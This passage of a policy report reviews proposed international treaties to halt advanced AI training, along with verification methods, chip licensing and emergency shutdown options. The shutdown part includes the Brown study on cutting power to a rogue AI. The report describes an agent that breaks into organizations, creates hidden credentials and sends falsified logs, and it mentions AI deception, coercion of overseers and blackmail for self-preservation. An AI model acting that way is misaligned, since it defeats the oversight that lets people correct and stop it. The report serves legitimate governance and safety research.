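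A lower limit would leave less room for cheating, but it would be harder to enforce. The drafters think governments could find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and clusters of 10,000 fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own that many. The drafters would consider lowering the limit to eight if 16 proved too generous.

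Sixteen chips are also enough to run many finished models, and the agreement would do little about this. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would also need to control how people run models, which is more intrusive. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough to do much of the work of creating superintelligence. But a model can be harmful long before it can do that work. A limit on new training would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because they already existed.

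### Monitoring the chips or switching them off

Under Article VII, chips in declared facilities could keep running as long as inspectors could tell that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Inspectors would stay on site and could use cameras, power measurements or devices on the chips. If the technical body decided that its methods weren't good enough for a facility, the operator would have to power the hardware off, and inspectors would keep checking that it was off.

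An agreement could begin with an extensive shutdown. Chips sold today lack secure monitoring features, and Scher and colleagues say that until better technology exists, governments would probably have to either use permanent inspectors or keep chips idle. Inspections would be less intrusive at military and intelligence data centers, which might persuade governments to sign but would mean the most secretive sites are monitored least.

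The same system would cover new chips. Inspectors would follow each one from the factory to its declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap the number made each year so that no country could build up a stock to use after leaving the treaty.

The drafters considered dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them. They estimate that a country would then be starting from nothing and might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, which would give other governments plenty of time to intervene. If the chips remain, a government could expel the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s and break the 10^24 limit seven hours later. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would take about five months. Other governments would have at most months to respond, and less if the country had several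 such sites or better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues still prefer monitoring, because dismantling the chips would also end useful services that existing models provide. Their choice depends on how quickly the other parties would react. Five months might be enough if those parties could agree on a response within weeks, but dismantling would be much safer if they argued about the evidence for half a year.

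### The ban on research

Better algorithms would slowly make the limit on hardware useless. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take 1/81 as much in four years, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and someone with 16 unmonitored chips could train it in about three weeks.

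Articles VIII and IX therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across many separate sites. Google DeepMind researchers have already trained models across distant machines with about a hundredth of the network bandwidth such training used to need, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025).

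Governments would have to punish people who did prohibited research and stop anyone from funding, publishing or teaching it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and monitors could track where they worked. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies together employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and probably only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. A large secret project would probably need some of these people, but the drafters admit that a few unknown researchers with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. This makes the research ban the hardest part of the agreement to check, even though the 16-chip limit depends on it.

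A halt could also delay AI safety research. Some developers hope that future AI systems will do much of this work, and nobody could build those systems during a halt. The drafters reply that early systems might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that people might not be able to trust the answers of stronger ones. They consider it irresponsible to stake everything on this plan.

But the agreement would also obstruct safety researchers who work without such systems. Many safety methods involve training a model to behave differently. In a run above 10^22 FLOP, researchers could use a new method only after the technical body had added it to the approved list, and either the United States or China could veto the addition. The exception for safety evaluations may not help, since evaluations test a model without changing it. The restriction would matter less if researchers could learn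 what they need to know about more powerful models by studying smaller ones.

The surveillance also worries people who fear authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could misuse records of what researchers do and central control of chips. They answer that superintelligence might otherwise leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is a long way off, governments would hold these powers for decades before the threat was near.

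### Countries that stay outside

As the example of the ten host states showed, a country can profit by staying out of an agreement. It can also hire unemployed researchers and catch up with the leaders while they are not advancing. The reward for staying out grows as members comply more fully.

Scher and colleagues try to reverse this incentive by reserving AI hardware for members. Members could buy chips and run data centers under supervision, while exporters would normally be refused permission to supply non-members. The threat of being cut off is credible because very few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of specialized memory. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, so a country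 without new supplies would gradually lose its computing capacity.

This would probably work on a country such as Malaysia, whose data centers depend on imported chips. A country with hardly any data centers would have less to lose, but it would also have little hardware to train anything with. A country with a large existing stock of chips would be a harder case, since 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, long before they wore out. It would be even harder if that country could make its own chips. China comes closest to this description, so the plan depends on China being a member from the start.

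The draft would still allow people in non-member countries to rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, so they could get many of the benefits of existing AI while their government refused all inspections. Scher and colleagues note that members could ban such rentals and also cut non-members off from AI models. Members would probably have to do this, since otherwise a government that wanted only to use AI would have little reason to let inspectors in.

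### Sanctions and military force

A country that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation. The other government would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the Executive Council then found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

Article XII would let a party take what the draft calls Protective Actions if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or was about to try. These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. A party could take them against members or non-members without the Council's permission. It would have to use force only as a last resort, limit harm to civilians, state its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. It could not annex territory or use the threat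 as an excuse to overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

Such a strike could start a war. Scher and colleagues argue that states already carry out such strikes when they feel threatened enough, citing the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. They say written rules would make the threat clearer to a potential violator and limit what the attacker may do. They think governments that see superintelligence as a prize must face a credible threat.

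The draft agreement's rules would only weakly restrain an attacker. The country that wants to strike decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, so the risk of a mistaken attack is the same as under MAIM. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but because it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A non-member that is attacked has made no promise not to retaliate. The draft bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," but only a very broad reading would count a training run as an armed attack.

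As with MAIM, the United States and China would find the threat hardest to carry out against each other, since an attack by either would risk nuclear war. For these two countries, the agreement would have to depend mainly on each believing that cheating was not worth the risk.

### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment abroad under the Council's control, or make them permanently unusable. This requirement is the closest the draft comes to full decommissioning. The other countries could still attack any superintelligence project the country started after leaving.

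The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity, seems very unlikely to hand over its hardware because it had decided to leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept that withdrawal is a problem and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest stronger safeguards that they did not include in the treaty text. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that would permanently disable the chips, or place important facilities in third countries, where others could seize them.

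The agreement has no end date. The drafters suggest that governments might relax it after safety researchers had spent years solving real problems and experts had agreed on which methods work. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a jointly monitored project to develop the technology carefully. But both Council members would have to consent to any relaxation, so a country that was behind when the halt began could stop the leader from resuming development long after everyone else thought it was safe. Either member could also refuse to tighten the limits when better algorithms made that necessary.

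### Chips that need permission to keep working

Al Ramiah and colleagues would build more of the enforcement into the hardware. Under what they call offline licensing, a chip could perform only a fixed number of operations before its owner needed a new license. To begin a pause, the responsible authority would stop issuing licenses. The system would also work for chips with no internet connection, because an official could deliver a license on a physical storage device.

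If each license covered 2.4 × 10^20 operations, a chip doing 4 × 10^14 per second would use it up in a week, so a busy data center would stop within about a week of being refused new licenses. That is fast enough for a suspension but too slow for most emergencies, unless the licenses were much smaller. Licensing each chip also wouldn't limit the size of a training run. Ten thousand chips with a week's license each could perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the MIRI limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognize that a developer could evade limits on single chips by splitting up its work, and they would combine licensing with checks across whole data centers.

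They report that a simple version could reach existing chips through a software update within a year, but that a skilled and well-funded operator might disable it. A tamper-proof version would require new or modified hardware and several years of research. They also propose locking models, so that a chip encrypts the weights during training and only approved hardware can run the trained model. This would help stop stolen copies from spreading, but it would not stop the developer from misusing its own model.

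They leave the training limit open and mention 10^25 FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling. Experts would lower it whenever a new model matched the performance of older ones with less computing. They also give an example limit for clusters of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at full speed, over 6,000 times the MIRI allowance for unmonitored chips. This limit would be far too high to prevent a secret 10^25 FLOP training run, because a cluster just below it could complete one in about three days.

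*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a moratorium on training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It followed a suggestion by Hausenloy and colleagues that an international organization should oversee such a moratorium until experts and policymakers were confident that more powerful systems could be developed safely. The later drafts add much more detail about the hardware.

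| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Banned above 10^24 FLOP, monitored above 10^22 | The same | Left open; 10^25 FLOP given as an example |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority, and a conference of all parties | An international body yet to be designed, advised by experts |
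| What stops | Large training runs, some research, and any chips that inspectors cannot check | Large training runs, with other chip clusters gathered and monitored | Training above the limit, and chips whose licenses have run out |
| How a halt ends | Both governments agree to relax the limits | The council approves higher limits | The authority raises the limit or resumes licensing |

### The missing political will

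Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign their agreement. They write that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt its development. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't claim that the political will exists either. Both groups wanted a workable plan ready in case governments changed their minds.

The MIRI drafters expect that leaders would act if they understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. A leader who accepts the 10% figure may act, but experts disagree about it, and under the game theory in the previous section, one government with a low estimate is enough to prevent a deal. A deal would also require the United States to give up its technological lead and both countries to let foreign inspectors into valuable data centers.

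Scher and colleagues offer a gradual route, which they call hypothetical. The two governments would start with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They would then open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential lists of data centers once a year and warn each other before large training runs. They would adopt binding limits only after testing ways to verify compliance.

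This gradual route conflicts with the drafters' warning about delay. Each year without limits, there are more chips to find, algorithms improve, and governments have more time to build secret facilities. If the early steps took five years, the 16-chip limit might already be too high when it came into force. The early steps would still be useful even if the two governments had not agreed to any limits, because a secure line and an up-to-date list of data centers would help in an emergency shutdown.

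## Verification studies: whether states could tell that data centers are off or within limits

The treaty drafts assume that inspectors could tell whether a data center is off or running only what the agreement allows. Several researchers have studied how inspectors might do this, though mostly in theory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: keeping the chips already monitored within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden existing chips. Inspectors have to succeed at all three, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever one they did badly.

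Most proposals focus on chips that inspectors can already see. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight proposals by task. Two had no measures for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap co-wrote one of them, the licensing plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

### Confirming that a known data center is off

Inspectors can check a complete shutdown with simple equipment, because chips cannot compute without electricity. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. A meter on the grid connection would show that load disappear, but the site could still be running on its own generators, so inspectors would also need to know what backup power it has and check that it is off. Thermal imaging is a separate check, since almost all the electricity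 a data center uses turns into heat.

When an operator needs to switch off the AI chips but keep other machines running, cameras or visiting inspectors could confirm that the chips have no power. AI chips need special racks, cooling and networking, so the operator could also show that they are off by taking them out and stacking them on a table, as Scher and Thiergart note. They think governments could have such checks in place within a year, given a political commitment like the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, but they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

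These checks are harder when AI chips share a building with other computers. Suppose a site with 100,000 H100s shuts down but secretly leaves 1,000 of them running. Those chips draw about 1.3 megawatts, which a meter would easily show if the rest of the site used nothing. But if the building also housed computers for banks and hospitals, whose load varied by a few megawatts during the day, the 1.3 megawatts could go unnoticed. Cutting power to the whole building would remove the doubt, but it would also shut down the banks' and hospitals' computers. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against putting AI chips and other important computers in the same data center. They also advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder.

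A suspension may last for years, so inspectors would have to keep checking. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors identify and count the chips, install cameras to watch them, and jointly guard the exits so nobody could remove any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that a declared building might hold chips its operator had not reported, or that staff might move some during a visit. Its suggested remedies include cameras in rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and checks on anything that leaves a room before inspectors have seen inside.

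A power check at one site cannot show whether copies of the model are running elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping a model's weights in a few very secure sites from the start of training.

### Checking what running chips are doing

A complete shutdown would end many useful services, so most of the research looks for ways to let permitted work continue. Limits are harder to verify than a shutdown, because training a model and using one both consist of basic arithmetic. The two often differ in how much power the chips use, but a government could disguise training if it accepted a modest loss of speed.

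One method would limit how fast groups of chips can communicate with each other. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange corrections to its weights, but when they answer users, each group of chips only has to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart propose arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They calculate that an operator who tried to train a large model on 128 such groups, over links that carry 125 kilobytes a second, could process about 12.5 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Even if better methods made this 100 times faster, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B.

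Inspectors could check these links with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. But the slow links might also block services that produce large files, such as images and video. They would also do little to prevent training that uses most of its computing to generate text for a model to learn from, because generating text doesn't need fast links.

Inspectors could also audit an operator's records. The operator would log what its chips had done, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether they got the same results. They would then compare the total verified work with the most the chips could have done in that time. The two totals may differ for innocent reasons. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a developer might report a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips had performed 1.5 × 10^25. Inspectors could not ignore that difference, because it is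 five times the MIRI draft's limit for a new model.

The audit requires computers that both governments trust, because the operator has to load its code and weights onto them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that building a facility with such computers could take one to six years.

### Chips that report their location or stop working

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let chips do some of the inspectors' work. One is the renewable usage license that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Another is remote disabling, in which a chip runs until it receives an order to stop. The order could take effect within seconds, but only if it reached the chip. An expired license would also stop a chip that had lost outside contact.

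Location checks measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometers from the server. With servers in several places, inspectors could work out roughly where the chip is, which would show whether someone had moved it to another continent but not which building it was in. Each chip would need a secret digital key so that no other computer could answer in its place. This method cannot confirm a shutdown, because a chip that does not reply may be disconnected rather than off.

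Many AI chips already have some of the features that verification would need. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software. Another, confidential computing, lets an outsider test a model without seeing its weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute has tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined.

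Baker and colleagues doubt that existing security features would withstand attacks by a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies in 2024. Engineers often cannot fix a hardware fault after a chip is made, so governments might have to replace chips on a huge scale. Replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

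In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that once governments committed to the work, usage licenses for existing chips would take one to three years to develop, and location checks two to four. A tamper-proof unit that could sit beside a chip and enforce many rules would take two to five years. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for controlling monitored chips as unfinished proposals. They left open whether add-on devices could cover every chip that lacks built-in security.

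Scher and Thiergart also think licenses on existing chips are very unlikely to resist tampering by a government, unless cameras or similar measures protect the chips. An agreement starting in 2026 would therefore have to rely on people and cameras, and could add the hardware later.

### Who would hold the keys

A chip recognizes a valid license or software update by its digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. According to Baker and colleagues, the key for system software is usually held by the company that sells the chip. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to let Nvidia decide whether Chinese data centers could run.

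The chip companies could instead transfer control to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate could then shut down a country's AI data centers remotely, but anyone who stole its key could do the same. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. This would make abuse less likely, but if both the United States and China had to approve a shutdown, whichever had broken the rules could block it.

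They also describe a weaker arrangement, in which each country issues licenses for its own chips through a small set of machines whose communications foreign inspectors can watch. The inspectors would know about every license but could not refuse one. Rival powers would probably find this arrangement easiest to accept, and it would suit a suspension, because each side mainly needs to know whether the other has restarted. However, a government would still have to ask the host state to stop a rogue AI running on foreign chips.

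### Six layers of checks

Because any one method might fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining six. These are security features in the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Ideally, each method could check the whole agreement by itself, so that the others would still work if a government found a way around one.

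Governments could use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering soonest, because these methods need little new technology. They depend on secrets being hard to keep in a large group. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal team for a secret project, and Baker and colleagues expect projects to need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research.

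Extra layers of verification help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three layers has a 50% chance of catching a violation. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches it is 87.5%. If they always fail together because the same tricks defeat all three, the chance is still only 50%.

Baker and colleagues point out that a government planning to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared facilities but only 30% at hidden ones, the government would use a hidden site and have a 30% chance of being caught.

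Even that could be enough to deter it. But a government that thinks AI is less dangerous gains more by running alone, so deterring it takes a higher chance of detection. In the illustrative model of two governments, one that puts the risk of disaster at 8% gains 2 by running alone, so a penalty of 10 deters it if the chance of detection is above 20%. A government that puts the risk at 3% gains 7, so inspectors would need more than a 70% chance of catching it.

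Baker and colleagues designed their layers for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a frontier model or serving one to millions of people. They do not claim that most of the layers could find a single copy of a rogue AI on a few machines.

### Tracking new chips

Inspectors have the best chance of keeping track of chips that have not been made yet. The treaty drafters pointed out that very few companies can make advanced chips or the equipment that produces them. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging used for frontier AI chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips.

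Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could already follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, as the MIRI draft requires, because governments could halt production if tracking failed. They also think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible for now because it would need to be too large and complex. If sales kept growing at the recent rate, tracked chips would account for about 60% of the world's AI computing power one year after tracking began.

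China is the main difficulty, because it makes some of its own AI chips. Foreign inspectors would have to watch Chinese factories and be confident that China had declared all of them. China would want the same assurance about factories elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the tracking properly, and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

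### The census of existing chips

Chips already in use are harder to find, because nobody kept a central register of sales. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many are unaccounted for. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

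Even when investigators know who owns a chip, they may not know where it is. The large data centers in Epoch's catalog held about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. Epoch estimates that the catalog covers 46% of the world's AI computing power. The largest new sites probably have faster chips than average, which would help explain why their share of computing power is higher than their share of chips.

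The 15% also reflects Epoch's search method, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to look only for the largest facilities. A government could order every company on its territory to report its chips, which would bring most existing chips into the system. Inspectors would then have to search only for chips that owners or governments had left out.

### What satellites and electricity records can find

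Satellites can search for data centers without the host state's permission. Cooling equipment usually distinguishes a data center from other buildings. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier that looks for data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four sites below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

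The results fit what engineers know about cooling. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Smaller data centers use cooling equipment that is common on other buildings.

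| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very low |

The 10-megawatt boundary is only a rough guide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single open study, and four small sites cannot show that satellites would always miss others like them. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods. A search also has to avoid too many false alarms, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers.

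Electricity records could narrow the search for data centers, which use large, steady amounts of power, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and many of them do no AI work. A 0.1-megawatt data center uses about as much power as a mid-size business, and the United States alone has millions of such businesses. Inspectors would also need the records from local utilities, and a cheating government could refuse to provide them.

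### Deliberate concealment

Deliberate concealment would make data centers of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of this range would be difficult to hide. They consider this estimate very uncertain. About a million chips might remain untraced, so the largest hidden site could hold roughly that many at most.

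Even a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would matter, since it could exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about a month. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size even if its owner made no effort to hide it.

Informants could fill some of the gap, because a large project needs builders, suppliers and technicians, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues note that attempts to avoid one kind of detection often involve more people, which creates more potential witnesses. Informants help least with small sites, which employ few people and leave fewer records.

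Inspectors would eventually have to enter a suspicious building to see what was inside. Koopmanschap and Barten ask only whether detection is technically possible, not whether law, commercial interests or national sovereignty would keep inspectors out, or what other governments would do after discovering a violation. Because the MIRI draft lets China veto inspections, the United States might strongly suspect a violation at a Chinese site but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

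### Why searching gets harder first

Better algorithms weaken a training limit and also make violations harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. A violation that once required a site large enough to detect by satellite would then fit in a site probably too small to detect that way.

Training across several sites has a similar effect. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory and using searches for secret buildings as a supplement.

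These changes affect the other two tasks less. Inspectors can watch a monitored chip or follow a new one from the factory no matter how few chips a violation requires. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the cost to rise as more owners become capable of breaking the rules, but the methods would still work. Searches get harder because a smaller site gives off less heat, uses less power, and leaves less paperwork and fewer witnesses.

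If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. The hidden stock could not grow after that, and its chips would wear out or become obsolete. Meanwhile, better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful, unless a research ban slowed that progress. Governments would therefore have a better chance of verifying an agreement if they signed it while dangerous training still needed very large sites.

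## Engineering and legal studies: whether one government can stop a system on its own territory

Inspectors can confirm a data center shutdown only after someone has carried it out. When two governments agree to a shutdown, private companies on each government's territory will have to do it. If a government cannot make those companies act in time, the other government has little reason to rely on its promise.

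In the illustrative model of two governments, at a 12% risk of disaster and without inspections, a government should stop only if it is more than 71% sure that its rival will. Suppose the United States sincerely intends to stop, but China sees a 40% chance that American courts or companies will delay the order. China would then be only 60% sure that the United States would stop, so it would do better to keep its own machines running. American good faith makes no difference, because machines left running are equally dangerous whether the government failed to stop them or secretly kept them on.

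Existing domestic powers matter most in an emergency shutdown, because officials may have no time to go to court or pass a law.

### The levels at which somebody can intervene

Factories have long had emergency stops, such as the automatic systems that halt a refinery process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what the equivalent would be for AI. It describes several levels at which somebody could interrupt an AI system, from the software down to the hardware and the building. Each level has an "intervention owner," the organization with technical control over it, which may not be the developer.

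The table applies this idea to a hosted system. The times are rough estimates for an owner who is willing to act and knows what to target.

| Level | Who can act | Time needed | Narrowest action | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and tools | The developer, or the business using the agent | Seconds to minutes | Block one user or agent | Few, but work already sent to other systems continues |
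| Model | The developer | Minutes | Withdraw one model | Every customer loses the model |
| Network | Internet companies and data-center operators | Minutes for one address, much longer for every path | Block one address | Other traffic may stop, while the machines keep computing |
| Chips and servers | The cloud provider or data-center operator | Minutes | Disconnect one chip | Anything else on those machines stops |
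| Building power | The operator or the utility | Minutes to days, depending on backup power | Cut off one building | Every tenant's systems stop |

The top level is the most precise. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, a security executive recommends that businesses give each AI agent a separate identity on their cloud platform and revoke that identity if the agent misbehaves. But this works only on permissions the business knows about, and stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system, which may complete the payment after the agent is off.

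ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% said their organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

A developer can shut down its own model faster than any government can. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that it now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues." Automation would remove the delay while staff decide what to do, but it would also make false alarms more damaging, because nobody would review the decision first. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could have their work disrupted overnight if a model they depended on became unavailable.

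A network block can contain a system that its developer can no longer control. In August 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised that emergency controls may have to cut the links between agents and the machines running their models, because stopping the agent's own processes may not be enough, Gulf News reports. The model runs on a server, while the agent software that gives it tools may run somewhere else. Once the link is cut, the model can't use those tools or direct the software.

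The right measure depends on the kind of incident. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge. The developer can stop the criminal by blocking an address or an account, but stopping the escaped agent may require several broader measures, controlled by different parties who have to coordinate. Officials would have to find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive measure that would end it, know whom to contact, and check that the measure had worked.

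These questions are useful for planning, but the answers may be hard to get in a crisis. An official who does not know which chips an agent is using cannot disconnect only those chips, and must either wait for better information or cut off a whole building that might be the wrong one. A list of emergency contacts at cloud providers and data centers would save time at whichever level officials chose to act.

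### The Brown study of cutting the power

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system in the United States escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power quickly. The study, led by Brown University political scientist Jeff Colgan, tested the common assumption that cutting the power would always work.

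Colgan and colleagues place a power cut at the bottom of a ladder of six responses. Each has its own way of failing:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
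| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet and data-center companies | Officials miss one of the paths, or lack suitable legal authority |
| 6. Disconnect the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses machines abroad |

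A power cut matters only if the earlier responses have failed. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or have no way to act. The AI might have compromised the monitoring and controls. People might also fail to agree in time that they had lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, so they may be more likely to occur together than they seem. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic published research in 2025 in which its top model at the time was willing to use blackmail when its "self-preservation" was under threat.

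In the study's deliberately modest main scenario, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines in a shared data center. The license gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it describes as consulting fees. It also creates new credentials for itself and sends the company falsified logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

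Colgan and colleagues chose this middle range because the law matters most there. In a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. With a weaker system, the company could presumably end the matter by revoking the agent's access. In their scenario, a dangerous agent runs on machines that investigators can identify, but no developer can switch off its software.

Either the company or the data center's operator could still have the rented machines turned off. If neither did so voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order, which takes time. The study calls disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop." It gives five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

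The machines would be hard to locate because a trained model can run at many small sites, which satellites would probably miss. Investigators would need the records of cloud providers and internet companies, and might need a court's permission to see them.

This method can establish that the law has a gap, because a single plausible case is enough to show that officials cannot count on a fast, lawful power cut. The ladder also shows which organization they would have to persuade at each step. The study cannot show how often the gap would matter, how many hours a judge would take, or whether a utility would comply with an urgent request that it was free to refuse. Only exercises with real companies and officials could answer those questions.

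The study covers only American domestic authority and agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work if an agent can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order. In that case, governments would have to consider worldwide last-resort measures.

### Data centers that keep running without the grid

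Data centers have backup generators for grid faults, and these would also power a rogue AI if a utility disconnected its building. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers kept running after losing their grid connection.

Virginia has an unusually dense cluster of data centers. A transmission failure caused about 70 of them to leave the grid in July 2024, and about 40 switched to backup generators in February 2025 after a fault on a high-voltage line, according to Awesome Capital's *Data center shutdowns spark grid* (2026). Those 40 had been using as much power as more than a million homes. In summer 2025, a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County, and the data centers it served used backup power for several days, according to the state's environmental regulator, which Gottlieb cites in *Data Centers and Outages*.

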